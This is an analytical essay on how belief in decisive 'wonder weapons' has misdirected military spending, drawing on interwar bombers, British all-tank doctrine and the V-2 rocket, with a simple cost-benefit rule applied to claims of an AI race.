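# Belief in decisive weapons: how it has misdirected military spending, and what that implies for AI races

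## What makes a weapon decisive, and how to judge money spent on one

A decisive technology is one that its backers expect to settle a war or a rivalry largely by itself. Governments have paid for such technologies many times in the past hundred years. Air forces placed this hope in bombers between the world wars, German leaders placed it in rockets, and American officials have since placed it in missile defence, lasers and, lately, artificial intelligence (AI). A wonder weapon, after the German *Wunderwaffe* of the Second World War, is a new weapon that people believe can reverse or decide a war. The term is now derisive because the German weapons did neither. Not every such hope was foolish, though, since the atomic bomb worked and permanently changed relations between states.

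When a state buys a weapon because it believes the weapon will win, whether the weapon does win is a natural but poor test of whether the state misdirected its money. A sensible purchase can turn out badly, and a weapon that did everything its designers promised may still have cost more than it was worth.

A single technology has rarely been decisive. *Technological Optimism and the Imagined Future*, by Regens, Uttley and Vandepeer, reviews the military record since the First World War. It calls a technology transformative if it quickly makes the existing way of fighting obsolete, and disruptive if it disturbs that way of fighting without overthrowing it. Most new weapons were only disruptive. Nuclear weapons are the paper's clearest transformative case, though it grants that the aircraft, tanks and submarines of 1914 to 1918 were transformative when taken together. The American military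 historian Trevor Dupuy also doubted that technology alone had decided success on the battlefield, and thought nuclear weapons might be the one exception, according to the Dupuy Institute's *Trevor Dupuy and Technological Determinism in Digital Age Warfare* (2018). *War and Technology* (2009), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, takes a milder position. It holds that technology shapes warfare more than any other outside force, but only "opens doors" to new possibilities.

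Superior arms may well have helped some countries dominate others, but theirs was a general advantage kept up over centuries, which a minister cannot get by paying for one rocket. Hariri and Wingender note in *A new data set on arms technology adoption 1816 2023* that many scholars credit superior arms, some above everything else, with the dominance that a few modestly sized European countries held over the rest of the world from the sixteenth century until the Cold War.

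### How a weapon can disappoint

The device may not work. The US Navy spent about $500 million over fifteen years on the rail gun, which fires projectiles using electromagnetic force instead of explosives, and cancelled it in 2021. According to Lin's *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (2026), the main reasons were that the barrels wore out quickly, the gun fired slowly, and ships had too little electrical power to spare.

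A weapon can also work but not change the outcome of a war. Germany's Me 262 was the first jet fighter to fly in combat. Lin groups it with the V-1 flying bomb and the V-2 rocket as weapons that were far more capable than ordinary ones, but came late and cost so much that their gains did not make up for the conventional arms Germany went without.

Or the weapon matters until the rival answers it. A countermeasure is anything a rival does to cancel or reduce a weapon's effect, and copying counts. In the early 1970s the United States began to put several separately aimed warheads on a single missile, expecting to keep the lead for a generation. The Soviet Union soon did the same, on heavier missiles that could carry more of them. (The belief that the rival will not get a turn has a name, the fallacy of the last move.)

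These failures require different kinds of evidence. Tests can show whether a missile flies, but not whether hitting the target would change the war, let alone how the enemy will have responded in five years' time. Weapons programmes mostly build and test, so they produce plenty of test results, and a weapon can look proven when only the easiest question has been answered.

### What else the money could have bought

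The opportunity cost of a weapon is the value of the best other use of the same money, labour and materials. It is easy to overlook because the alternative was never built. Lin observes that a failed innovation can leave a military weaker than before, since the same resources could have strengthened it in another way, and existing forces may decay in the meantime.

Kuo (2022) argues in *Dangerous Changes* that armed services usually pay for a new capability by running down old ones, so an innovation helps only if it creates more combat power than it destroys. In principle, a service should move resources into the new capability until the last unit moved adds only as much combat power as it removes elsewhere, but in peacetime nobody knows where that point is. Kuo argues that the danger of a net loss is greatest when a military has a commitment-resource gap, meaning more tasks than it has the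 means to carry out. It then badly needs a cheaper way to do them, and may give up capabilities that work before it has good evidence that the replacement will.

A weapons programme can have drawbacks that don't appear in its accounts. In 2016 the Pentagon was pursuing its "third offset", a drive to restore the American technological lead. *Five Costs of Military Innovation* (Andrews and Macdonald, 2016) warned that this drive might let counterinsurgency skills decline after a decade of investment in them, and that unmanned weapons would make the military more dependent on satellites, which an enemy could attack.

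Refusing to spend can also be a mistake. In 1977 government auditors criticised the satellite navigation system now known as GPS because its future users had not formally established a need for it. At the start of the 1991 Gulf War, a portable receiver still weighed eight kilograms. By Lin's account, GPS is now part of nearly every mobile platform the American military has, and the military relies on it enough to worry about the dependence. Had the government abandoned GPS because of the early doubts, it would have saved money but lost a system its forces now use widely.

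### Bad decisions and bad outcomes

Decision theorists have long distinguished the quality of a decision from the quality of its outcome. "A decision is therefore a bet", wrote Ward Edwards, one of the founders of the field, and a bet must be judged by its stakes and odds. Most people accept this but find it hard to practise. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked twenty students to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case a physician chose a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but which killed 8 per cent of patients. The students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, though the physician had known the same things in both cases.

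Twenty students is a small sample, and because each saw both endings, many remembered their earlier rating and repeated it. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people, each of whom read only one ending. The gap widened, with ratings of 1.81 for the physician whose patient lived and 0.45 for the one whose patient died. It was still roughly two-thirds of a standard deviation among people who said that outcomes should not count.

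Baron and Hershey describe two situations in which results are still useful evidence about a decision. In the first, the decision-maker knew things that the judge does not, so a bad result gives some reason to suspect that the odds looked bad at the time. This matters most when decision-makers have a motive to mislead, as they often do in weapons programmes. Lin describes managers who compete for the same budget and have little to gain from candour. Their deliberately optimistic forecasts are called strategic misrepresentation. The second situation is a run of similar decisions. Someone who draws cards from an unknown pack learns from each draw how many red ones it probably holds. In the same way, the next minister ought to know how forty programmes with similar promises turned out, even though one failed rocket shows little about whether it was reasonable to build it.

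### A rule for the decision

A simple rule puts these considerations together. Fund the weapon when

pV + rD > C

Here p is the chance that the weapon works in time, V is its value if it does, and C is the value of the best other use of the resources. r is how much one's own programme lowers the chance that the rival gets the weapon first, and D is the harm if the rival does. V, C and D must be in the same unit. The figures below are invented.

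| Situation | pV | rD | Total | C | Fund? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weapon on its own merits | 0.1 × 100 = 10 | left out | 10 | 20 | No |
| A rival is building it | 10 | 0.15 × 100 = 15 | 25 | 20 | Yes |
| The rival turns out not to be building it | 10 | 0 × 100 = 0 | 10 | 20 | No |
| The programme provokes the rival into starting | 10 | −0.05 × 100 = −5 | 5 | 20 | No |

In every row, the weapon has the same one-in-ten chance of working and would be worth the same if it did. The decision changes only with the belief about somebody else's laboratory, and it changes back if that belief is corrected. With these figures, the project passes once r exceeds 0.10.

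One can think of r as the chance that the rival gets the weapon first if one does nothing, minus the chance if one builds it. If the rival is not trying, both chances are zero and so is r. But r is also zero if the rival will get the weapon first whatever one does, a possibility that advocates of racing mention less often. If one's programme frightens an idle rival into building the weapon, r is negative and the programme does harm on top of what it costs.

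Each of the three kinds of disappointment lowers either p or V in the rule. A device that may not work has a low p, while one that works but makes little difference has a low V. Countermeasures also lower V, by shortening the time the weapon is useful. Suppose the 100 in the table stands for four years of advantage at 25 a year. If the rival copies the weapon after one year, V falls to 25 and pV to 2.5.

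The rule treats the choice as all or nothing, but governments can usually buy in stages. Suppose a trial costing 2 of the 20 would show with certainty whether the weapon works. The state then pays the other 18 only in the one case in ten where it does, so the expected gain is 0.1 × (100 − 18) − 2, or 6.2. Buying in stages makes the project worth funding even without a rival, though it was not worth funding as a single purchase. Real trials are less conclusive, but a government that thinks it has no time for one gives up the cheapest way to make a long shot worth funding.

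Race framing, which means presenting a technology as a contest in which coming second is a grave loss, supplies that urgency. It also raises decision-makers' estimates of both r and D. Raising D alone can be enough to change the decision. If the loss from coming second were 10,000 instead of 100, the invented project would pass as soon as r exceeded one in a thousand, and nobody can estimate a rival's intentions that precisely. The loss feared in debates on AI is this large, because people speak of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals.

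The whole decision may depend on whether a rival is really racing, which is a separate question from how people talk and is often the estimate with the weakest evidence. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, treated the rhetoric of an AI race as a subject in itself, but noted that some of it reflected real shifts in strategy, such as China's announced aim of global leadership. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a sceptical passage: "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win." Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They want the United States to avoid provoking it into doing so, which is the fear in the bottom row of the table. However, *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a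 2018 order from China's leadership to occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies. The same paper acknowledges that Beijing's internal deliberations are opaque and that scholars must infer its intentions from public messages and successive revisions of its rules.

### Which cases to count

If we judge a weapon programme by comparing it with past ones, the choice of past programmes matters a good deal. People remember spectacular failures, which are famous because they failed, and forget dull ones. Lin remarks that we hear little today of innovations that experience showed were not worth the trouble, and Andrews and Macdonald add that for each success there were many ideas and prototypes that never got that far.

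Kuo complains that scholars of military innovation have built and tested virtually all their theories on changes that improved performance. Stephen Rosen left clearly mistaken innovations out of *Winning the Next War* (1991), one of the books that set the field's agenda, because an extensive search of the American military had turned up "no clear-cut cases". Even if that search was thorough, scholars who take innovation to mean improvement will not find many bad innovations.

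Another invented example shows the effect on p. If governments have backed twenty weapons as decisive and three of them worked, the true rate is 15 per cent. A reader of accurate books on successful innovation sees only those three and concludes that bold programmes work, while a reader of equally accurate books on Hitler's wonder weapons sees four or five of the failures and concludes that they never do.

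A fair set of cases must therefore be selected by what people believed when they committed the money, regardless of how things turned out. It has to include the atomic bomb as well as the V-2, and weapons that people doubted but that later proved their worth, such as GPS. It also needs cases where the feared rival really was working on the weapon and cases where it was not. For each programme, one would want to know what the people in charge could have known at the time, what they spent, and what alternatives they turned down to fund it. Ideally the set would also contain weapons that governments considered and refused, since without them nobody can tell how often caution was a mistake. These cases are the hardest to find because refused weapons leave few records.

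## Bombers and tanks between the world wars, 1919 to 1945

After the First World War, the bomber and the tank each had supporters who expected it to win the next war almost unaided. Much of their appeal was that they might avoid a repeat of the Western Front, where armies had fought for four years and lost millions of lives while the line of trenches moved little. Aircraft could fly over the trenches, and tanks could drive across them. Britain took up both ideas and tried both against Germany, with different results.

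### The case for the bomber

The Italian general Giulio Douhet made the fullest case for the bomber in *The Command of the Air* (1921). He reasoned that the sky was too large to guard, so a defender could not know where to send his fighters. The side that struck first would destroy the enemy's aircraft on the ground and then attack his cities with explosives, incendiaries and poison gas. Civilians would not stand this for long, and would force their government to make peace before its army had finished mobilising. Douhet thought such a war might be more humane than the First World War because it would be shorter.

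Sir Hugh Trenchard, who led Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF) through the 1920s, had commanded the bombers that raided Germany in 1918. He later said that bombing's effect on morale was twenty times its material effect, but he had no measurements to support this ratio. He also had an institutional interest in the claim, because an air force that could win wars alone had a good reason to stay independent of the army and navy. In November 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister who was then a senior cabinet member, told the House of Commons that "the bomber will always get through". Baldwin was pleading for disarmament, but he accepted the airmen's premise and saw no defence except to kill the enemy's women and children faster than the enemy killed one's own.

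The British air staff estimated from a few German raids in 1917 and 1918 that each ton of bombs would cause about fifty casualties, killed and wounded. In 1937 planners forecast that a German attack lasting sixty days would kill 600,000 people and injure 1.2 million, which at fifty casualties a ton implies 600 tons of bombs a day. *War of attrition* (Harrison and Voth, 2025) gives the actual toll as 41,000 dead and about as many seriously injured in the year to July 1941. The deaths were 7 per cent of the number forecast, over a period six times as long.

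Germany suffered far more, because the Allies dropped more than 25 times as many tons on it as it had dropped on Britain. But the rule of fifty casualties a ton was badly wrong there too. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945), the official American inquiry, put German casualties at a minimum of 305,000 killed and 780,000 wounded. That is fewer than two casualties a ton, even counting only the 632,000 tons that the Survey records for 1943 and the second half of 1944.

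Baldwin's sentence was a fair description of the air defences he knew in 1932, when bombers flew about as fast as fighters and nobody had radar. It soon went out of date. British scientists demonstrated radar in 1935, and at the end of 1937 the government began to favour fighters, partly because they cost less than bombers. In 1940 radar and fighters together denied Germany control of the air over Britain by day. The prediction about morale had weaker support from the start, since it rested on the same handful of raids. Yet it was popular all over Europe, and for the first months of the war neither side dared to bomb the other's cities. Harrison and Voth point out that governments had valued long-range bombers more as a deterrent than as a means of victory, and that in 1939 neither side had a plan for economic warfare from the air.

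### How close the bombs fell

The RAF began by attacking particular factories and oil plants in daylight. Losses to German defences were so heavy that it switched to flying at night. Crews on these night raids reported hitting their targets. In 1941 Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, had his assistant David Bensusan-Butt check the reports against 633 photographs taken from the bombers, according to Fandom's *Butt Report*. Of the aircraft recorded as attacking their target, one in three had come within five miles of it. The share was two in three over the French ports but one in ten over the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial district. It was two in five at full moon and one in fifteen at new moon.

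A five-mile radius is a generous standard, since it covers nearly eighty square miles. Butt also counted only the crews who claimed to have attacked, so the share of all aircraft sent out that came within five miles of the target was lower. Postwar studies found that 49 per cent of the bombs dropped between May 1940 and May 1941 had landed in open country.

Britain kept spending on bombers but changed their target. Crews could find nothing smaller than a town at night, so a directive of February 1942 made towns the target, on the argument that destroying workers' homes and public services would also stop the factories. Britain had had few other ways to strike at Germany since the fall of France, and Churchill had written in September 1940 that "the Bombers alone provide the means of victory". At the start of 1940, the RAF's Bomber Command had 438 aircraft available, none of them heavy four-engined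 bombers.

Better navigation helped less than its designers had hoped. Gee, a radio aid that came into use in 1942, could locate an aircraft only to within a diamond-shaped area three to four miles long, according to a Government of Canada history of the air war. That April, 69 aircraft flew to Cologne with orders to bomb using Gee alone, and some of the bombs fell ten miles from the city.

The Americans arrived in 1942 with another theory, which was to bomb by day and destroy a few industries on which all the others depended. They trusted a new bombsight, the Norden, to make their bombing accurate enough. Their crews had been very accurate over practice ranges, but over Germany they faced cloud, smoke and gunfire, and the formations they flew for protection spread the bombs. The Survey found that only about 20 per cent of the bombs aimed at precision targets fell within 1,000 feet of the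 aiming point, though the figure reached 70 per cent in February 1945.

The raids on Schweinfurt, where factories made about half of Germany's ball bearings, were a favourable test of the theory because German industry depended on bearings. On 17 August 1943 the Americans sent 200 bombers and lost 36. They returned on 14 October with 228 and lost 62. In September, between the raids, Schweinfurt's output had fallen to 35 per cent of its earlier level, yet the Survey found no evidence that the raids measurably affected essential war production. German firms drew on their stocks, redesigned machines to use other kinds of bearing and spread production over more sites. The Americans could not sustain such losses and left the town alone for four months, which gave the Germans time to make repairs.

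### What bombing did to Germany

The Survey is still a main source on this, and on what the V-weapons cost Germany. The US Secretary of War set it up in November 1944 on President Roosevelt's instructions. Franklin D'Olier chaired it, and the economist John Kenneth Galbraith was among the directors. It had posts for 300 civilians and 850 officers and enlisted men, who followed close behind the front to secure German records and questioned nearly all the surviving leaders. They could not inspect targets in areas under Soviet control. Harrison and Voth add that the Germans whom the staff questioned had no obvious reason to tell the truth. The smaller British survey is also open to question, because Solly Zuckerman, who led it, had argued during the war for bombing railways, which his team later judged to have been the most effective target.

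The evidence supports half of the interwar prediction about morale. German civilians under attack lost faith in victory and in their leaders, and wanted above all for the war to end. But they kept working. They lived in a police state, which arrested one German in every thousand for a political offence in 1944, and they had no way to bring about peace. The heaviest bombing also did not demoralise people more than lighter bombing.

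Later research gives morale more weight than the Survey did. Voth and three colleagues studied 911 German cities and found that, in those bombed at least once, the chance of a resistance group starting up was 7.6 per cent in a month without bombing and 17.6 per cent in a month with it. Fighter aces also shot down fewer aircraft after their home towns were bombed. But a few more resistance groups fell far short of the popular revolt that Douhet expected.

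The bombing of Hamburg came closest to being decisive. In three night raids in July and August 1943, the RAF destroyed about a third of the city's houses, and Albert Speer, the armaments minister, told Hitler that a series of such attacks might end the war quickly. The RAF went on to destroy one major city after another, but according to the Survey, none of the later raids caused the same shock.

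German arms production tripled between early 1941 and the summer of 1944. Some of the increase was propaganda, because the index used to measure it was meant partly to make Speer look good, but Harrison and Voth accept most of it as real. To estimate how much production the bombing had prevented, the British survey team compared 21 heavily bombed towns with 14 that had largely escaped. Output rose in both groups between April 1943 and June 1944. Total output in the bombed towns fell 13.7 per cent short of the comparison group's, but war production fell only 6 per cent short, because German managers shifted the losses to civilian goods. The true loss was probably higher, since the comparison misses any harm that spread from the bombed towns to the others.

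Ehlers, in *Bombers, 'Butchers,' and Britain's Bête Noire*, an article in the RAF's journal, gives a much higher estimate of the production lost to bombing. He argues that from 1943 bombing prevented Germany from building 30,000 tanks and 55,000 aircraft. His claim that the Ruhr raids of spring 1943 halted the growth of arms output for a time is well supported, and Harrison and Voth date the first shortfall to the same months. The totals are harder to believe, because the Survey counted only 14,000 tanks and related vehicles built in the ten months from October 1943, and estimated that attacks on the tank plants in that period had reduced output by several hundred.

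Bombing had its large effects in the last year of the war. German forces depended on synthetic oil plants, which were making 316,000 tons a month when the main attacks began in May 1944. By September, output had fallen to 17,000 tons. The bombers kept up these attacks, as they had not at Schweinfurt. Several thousand workers had Leuna, the largest plant, partly running again about ten days after the first raid, so the bombers returned, attacking it 22 times in all. Over a year they flew 6,552 sorties against the plant and held it to an average of 9 per cent of its capacity. The fuel shortage grounded aircraft and cut pilot training, and early in 1945 it left 1,200 German tanks stranded on the Vistula, where the Soviet army overran them.

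Attacks on canals and railways did even more, and the Survey called them the decisive blow to the German economy. Railways loaded about 900,000 freight cars in a week of August 1944 and 214,000 in a week of early March 1945. Germany was also losing territory by then, but the British team compared 31 railway districts and found that the whole decline had come in the 23 that the Allies bombed. War production fell a month or two after rail traffic did, faster than the loss of territory can explain.

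The Survey concluded that Allied air power "was decisive in the war in Western Europe". This claim is broader than Douhet's because it covers patrols against submarines and support for the armies as well as bombing. It is also weaker, because it describes a war that the Allies had always planned to win by invasion. According to American Heritage's *Was It Worth The Effort?* (2026), Speer thought bombing could have won the war without a landing, while Hermann Göring, who commanded the German air force, thought air power alone could never have done so. The bombing also took years, and 72 per cent of all the bombs that hit Germany fell after 1 July 1944, nearly five years into the war.

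### The price, and what Germany paid to defend itself

Estimates of how much of the British war effort went into bombing vary widely. Some critics have put it at a third. The Survey's figure of 40 to 50 per cent of British war production is not comparable, because it covers all the air forces, including the fighters that defended Britain. *Britain 1939-1945*, a doctoral thesis by Fahey that included the cost of everything from airfields to training, puts bombing at £2.78 billion, or about 12 per cent of military spending. The historian Richard Overy counted hours of work and combat instead of money and reached about 7 per cent for the war as a whole. The thesis also gives an average of £2,911 per sortie, which cannot be right because it would require some 955,000 sorties, more than twice as many as Bomber Command flew. That number is close to the tons of bombs it dropped, so the £2,911 may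 be the cost per ton.

Even 7 per cent is a lot for one method of attack, and the figure doesn't account for the skill of the people involved. The Survey counted 79,281 British and 79,265 American airmen lost in all air operations of the European war. Fahey concludes that Britain could not afford the offensive and that it contributed heavily to the country's poverty afterwards.

The war against submarines offers an unusually direct comparison between bombing and another use of the same resources. In the spring of 1943, a heavy aircraft was much more useful over the Atlantic than over a submarine pen. For several months in 1942 and 1943, the American bombers' chief targets were German submarine bases and building yards. The bombs could not get through the pens' twelve feet of concrete, and the Survey judged that these attacks accomplished little. Long-range patrol bombers with radar, working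 with warships, raised submarine losses to a catastrophic level in the spring of 1943.

Defenders of the bombing offensive reply that its main benefit was to draw fighters, guns and labour away from the fronts, not to reduce German factory output. By Ehlers's figures, about 11,000 of Germany's 15,000 anti-aircraft guns were inside the country in early 1943, when its armies in Russia badly needed guns that could destroy tanks. By January 1944 only 17 per cent of the German fighter force was still in the east. Speer recalled that in 1944 another 1 to 1.5 million people were working on air-raid precautions and repairs.

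Allied bombing did divert German resources, but that benefit needs some discounting. Ehlers grants that many of the gun crews were too old or too young for the front. Germany's raids on Britain also diverted resources. By 1941 air-raid work occupied 700,000 British people full time and 1.5 million part time, which weakened British forces in the Atlantic, Greece, North Africa and the Far East. Harrison and Voth still call the German offensive a clear failure. Diversion helps the attacker only if it takes more from the defender than the attacker can comfortably spare, and the Allies were committing a great deal. Each side lost around 40,000 aircraft, but the Allied aircraft were more valuable and carried more men. German air commanders calculated in 1943 that they could win on those terms, but they underestimated how fast the Allies could replace their losses.

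The exchange also became far more favourable to the Allies from early 1944, when long-range fighters began escorting the bombers under orders to seek out the German fighters that came up to attack. The Allies claimed to have destroyed more than 1,100 of these a month from January to March. German factories replaced the aircraft, with a record 39,807 accepted that year, but Germany could not replace the trained pilots. When the Allies landed in Normandy in June, the Germans had 80 operational aircraft there to oppose them. Harrison argues more generally that economic warfare and combat usually reinforced each other rather than acting as substitutes, whereas Douhet had hoped that bombing would replace fighting on the ground.

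### Tanks on their own

While the RAF prepared for its independent war, the British army was working on another way to avoid trench warfare. Colonel J. F. C. Fuller and Captain Basil Liddell Hart, the best-known writers on the subject, wanted a force almost entirely of tanks. It would beat the enemy's tanks, drive deep into his rear and paralyse his headquarters. Infantry and artillery would follow to hold the ground, because they would only slow the tanks down during the battle. Fuller claimed that one such division would be worth four or more of the existing kind in a major war. The army did not go quite that far, but its last armoured division before the war had only one infantry battalion, compared with the four that later became standard.

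Germany's armoured divisions trained tanks, infantry, artillery and engineers to fight together, much as German assault troops had done in 1918, but with motor vehicles and radios. They placed anti-tank guns well forward. If enemy tanks appeared, the German tanks were to fall back and draw them onto the guns.

Kuo (2021) argues in *The Promise and Surprising Peril of Military Innovation*, a draft of the argument he published a year later in *Dangerous Changes*, that the British were more radical than the Germans. In his account, the Germans added tanks to methods they already trusted, while the British tried to do without those methods. The popular account of what followed instead has inventive Germans defeating conservative British generals.

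The two armies met in North Africa, where the British lost repeatedly from March 1941 to June 1942 despite having most of the advantages. They usually had more infantry, tanks and artillery than the enemy, their tanks were at least as good, and the open desert was the ground that tank enthusiasts had hoped for. General Erwin Rommel used his anti-tank guns to lure British tanks and protect his own forces, and the British tanks charged the guns without the artillery fire that might have silenced them. Two attempts to relieve the besieged port of Tobruk failed in May and June 1941. A third succeeded that winter, though many tanks were lost, but Rommel took the port in June 1942 after the Battle of Gazala. British infantry suffered too. They had learned to rely on tanks for protection, and refused to move until the tank battle was under way.

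The British army did better as it went back to older methods. At Alam Halfa, in late August and early September 1942, British tanks and anti-tank guns held their fire in the folds of a ridge until the Germans were within 300 yards, and more than 100 field guns then joined in. General Bernard Montgomery spent the next weeks retraining his divisions to attack as the British had done in 1918, with infantry advancing behind a moving curtain of shellfire. He expected the second Battle of El Alamein to last ten to twelve days and told the medical services to prepare for 13,000 casualties. The battle lasted twelve days, and his army suffered 13,110 casualties.

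### Why the British army gambled

Kuo's explanation starts from the gap between a government's commitments and its resources. The government can close it by giving up commitments or spending more, but both are politically painful, and a new weapon seems to offer an alternative. If commitments are growing or resources are shrinking, but not both, the military service can usually experiment patiently. Kuo expects trouble when both happen at once, which he calls a "wicked mismatch".

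The British army was in this position. After 1918 it had to garrison an empire that had grown from a fifth to a quarter of the world's land, deal with an insurgency in Ireland and, later, help guarantee the borders between Germany and its western neighbours. Within two years of the armistice, the army shrank from 3.5 million men to 350,000. In 1919 the cabinet told the armed services to assume there would be no great war for ten years, and it kept renewing that assumption until 1932. Even after that, most of the money for rearmament went to the air force and the navy.

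In the theory's next stage, officers who fear for their service's future become receptive to radical proposals. Supporters of the all-tank force promised that it would win great wars, police the colonies and disperse rioters with fewer men. Because the budget was fixed, any money for tanks had to come from another branch, so the plan included spending less on infantry and artillery from the beginning.

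Officers then treated weak evidence for tanks as stronger than it was, an example of the motivated reasoning that Lin lists as one cause of technological optimism. In 1927 the army's experimental mechanised force lost a race for a piece of high ground to an infantry division that had marched overnight. A year later it managed only a stalemate against a similar opponent. In 1934 a larger force had three days to destroy an enemy's supply and command centres, but the defenders trapped it with mines and anti-tank guns. The Royal Tank Corps blamed the commander. Liddell Hart complained that umpires marked anti-tank guns with flags, which were "cheap to provide and easy to wave", whereas real guns were expensive.

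He had some excuse, because the director of the 1928 exercises admitted that he had designed them to bring out the force's limitations, and the army was so poor that one experimental tank could cost more than a year's budget for tank trials. Such poor trials were weak evidence for or against tanks. But the critics had other grounds for doubt. German guns had destroyed British tanks in 1917 and 1918, and the tanks of the 1920s still broke down on short journeys.

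When war comes, a service that gave up proven skills for an unproven one finds that the new force cannot do what its backers promised and the old force is no longer there to help. It has to relearn what it discarded, and Kuo treats such a reversal as a sign that the innovation did harm.

Kuo chose North Africa between February 1941 and November 1942 as his test case because, leaving aside how each side organised its tanks, one would expect Britain to win. The period also includes both British defeats and the British recovery. Rommel may have been a better general, but he was there for most of the defeats and for the recovery, so his skill alone cannot explain the change. The period ends in November 1942 because the American landings that month complicate any later comparison.

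Kuo argues against four other explanations for Britain's poor tank development. Lack of money alone might have spoiled it, but the Treaty of Versailles had forbidden Germany to own tanks, and by August 1939 Britain was building more of them each month than Germany was. The technology might have been too disruptive for any army to use well, but the British and German armies both had it. British strategic tradition favoured the navy, but that would be expected to produce a cautious army, not a radical one. Regimental and cavalry traditions might have prevented the different arms from cooperating, but most officers, and every head of the army, accepted mechanisation, and former cavalry regiments fought in the desert much like those of the tank corps.

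These replies are persuasive against each rival explanation alone, but less so against several causes acting together. The improvement of 1942 also had causes other than the return to old methods. By the second Battle of El Alamein, Britain had American Sherman tanks, better anti-tank guns and short supply lines, while Rommel was short of fuel. Kuo himself says that battles have more than one cause. He also treats the German army only as a comparison, because his theory predicts harm under a double squeeze but not success without one. One well-studied failure makes the mechanism believable, but it cannot show how often armies under the same pressure gamble and win.

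Britain's bombing campaign began under similar pressure in 1940, when Britain was committed to defeating Germany but had hardly any means of doing so. But Britain kept its fighters and its navy, and later had the support of American industry, so it could survive three years in which the bombers achieved little and keep funding them until they found important targets in oil plants, canals and railway yards. American planners had included oil on their target list, but Douhet and Trenchard had expected bombing to work by breaking civilian morale. The bombers also needed escorts, which believers in the self-defending bomber had thought unnecessary.

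The tank brigades had no such margin. Their backers had already counted on spending less on infantry and artillery, and choosing better targets could not make up for the missing guns. The army kept its tanks after 1942 but gave up the idea that they should fight alone.

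## How the V-2 rocket won its funding, 1930 to 1944

The V-2 was only a list of requirements when the German army adopted it in 1936, and the army's largest rocket engine produced 6 per cent of the thrust the rocket would need. Bombers and tanks, by contrast, were already in service when their supporters promised that they would win wars.

The V-2, which its designers called the A-4, was the first ballistic missile used in war. A ballistic missile burns its fuel early in its flight, then coasts to the target like a shell. The V-2 was 14 metres long, weighed nearly 13 tonnes and burned alcohol with liquid oxygen. Gyroscopes kept it steady by moving vanes on its fins and in its exhaust. It could fly about 320 km with a warhead of just under a tonne, three-quarters of it explosive, according to *The Threat From Long-Range Weapons*, a chapter of the British official history. It fell faster than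 sound, so nobody on the ground could hear it coming or shoot it down.

The rocket's range depended on stopping the engine at exactly the right speed. A projectile's range grows roughly with the square of its speed, so a 0.1% error in speed changes the range by about 0.2%, or half a kilometre in 250. The army wanted roughly this accuracy but never got it, and in practice the crews could aim only at a large city. Walter Dornberger, the artillery officer who ran the programme, admitted in *The German V-2*, an account he gave to an American audience in 1962, that a quarter of the rockets fell outside a target circle of 18 miles.

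### An artillery officers' project

The idea came from Karl Becker, who headed the ballistics and munitions section of Army Ordnance, the army's weapons office. He had worked on the Paris Gun, which fired about 320 shells into Paris from 80 miles away in 1918, to little effect. From 1929 he investigated rockets as a way to overcome the limits of artillery, and at first he wanted long-range rockets mainly to carry poison gas. Dornberger said the army had been looking for a weapon that the Treaty of Versailles did not forbid. The historian Michael Neufeld, interviewed in the National WWII Museum's *Wernher von Braun and the Nazi Rocket Program* (2019), calls this a myth and says the treaty's silence on rockets was unimportant.

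In 1932 Ordnance recruited Wernher von Braun, a twenty-year-old engineering student who belonged to an amateur rocket club and wanted to build spaceships. In December 1934 his group launched two small rockets, which climbed about a mile and a half. One officer was so impressed that he proposed mass-producing a larger copy at once. *Engineering Consent* (Petersen 2005) recounts that von Braun argued against this because the rocket was inaccurate and unreliable, and a disappointment might weaken the case for bigger ones. His advice was sound, and it also kept the army paying for the rocket he wanted to build.

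Hitler's rearmament provided the money. In 1935 the Luftwaffe, which wanted rocket engines for aircraft, agreed to share the cost of a research centre at Peenemünde on the Baltic coast. The centre opened in May 1937, and by Dornberger's figures the army eventually spent 300 million marks on building and running its part. Secrecy protected the spending from scrutiny. In his memoirs, Dornberger recalled buying Christmas sparklers in the summer of 1933 to ignite test engines. The budget office stopped asking what they were for after he replied that they were for experiments, and then that the experiments were secret.

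In January 1936 Becker told Dornberger that he would have to prove the rocket's military value to get more money. Dornberger gave him a specification instead of proof. The rocket would have twice the range of the Paris Gun, carry a hundred times as much explosive, and fit through European railway tunnels. By Dornberger's own account, nobody above him ever gave the group a written requirement for a weapon. The people who wanted to build the rocket therefore also decided what the army needed. General von Fritsch, the army's commander-in-chief and an artilleryman, visited the test site in March 1936 and approved the concept.

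He had seen engines and heard about two short flights, which was some evidence that a larger rocket might work, but nobody had comparable evidence of what it would do to an enemy. Ordnance officers believed that the rocket's sudden appearance would cause great physical and psychological damage, and they warned that other countries might get there first. They had little information about those countries. Petersen lists a military attaché's partly wrong report on the American rocket pioneer Robert Goddard, an American science newsletter, and news of a small rocket that had flown from New York across the Hudson to New Jersey.

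### The fight over priority

After the war, Dornberger said that Hitler had starved the programme until July 1943, and many popular histories repeated it. Neufeld, in *Hitler, the V-2, and the Battle for Priority, 1939-1943*, checked this account against wartime files and found that most of it was wrong. The files show a rating that kept changing but rarely stayed low for long. ("SS" in the table was a priority level and had nothing to do with Heinrich Himmler's SS.)

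| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| September 1939 | The army's commander-in-chief calls the project "particularly urgent" and moves the deadline from 1943 to September 1941 |
| October 1939 | Hermann Göring gives its construction work first priority, alongside submarines and the main combat aircraft |
| November 1939 | Hitler cuts its steel quota from 6,000 to 2,000 tonnes a month |
| July 1940 | Göring's new list omits it; officials restore it about two weeks later |
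| September 1940 | It falls to third priority |
| October 1940 | It rises to second, which Hitler confirms in November |
| March 1941 | Development gets the top rating, "SS", and the factory the next one down |
| September 1941 | The factory gets the top rating too |
| June 1943 | The whole programme gets a new rating above all other arms production |

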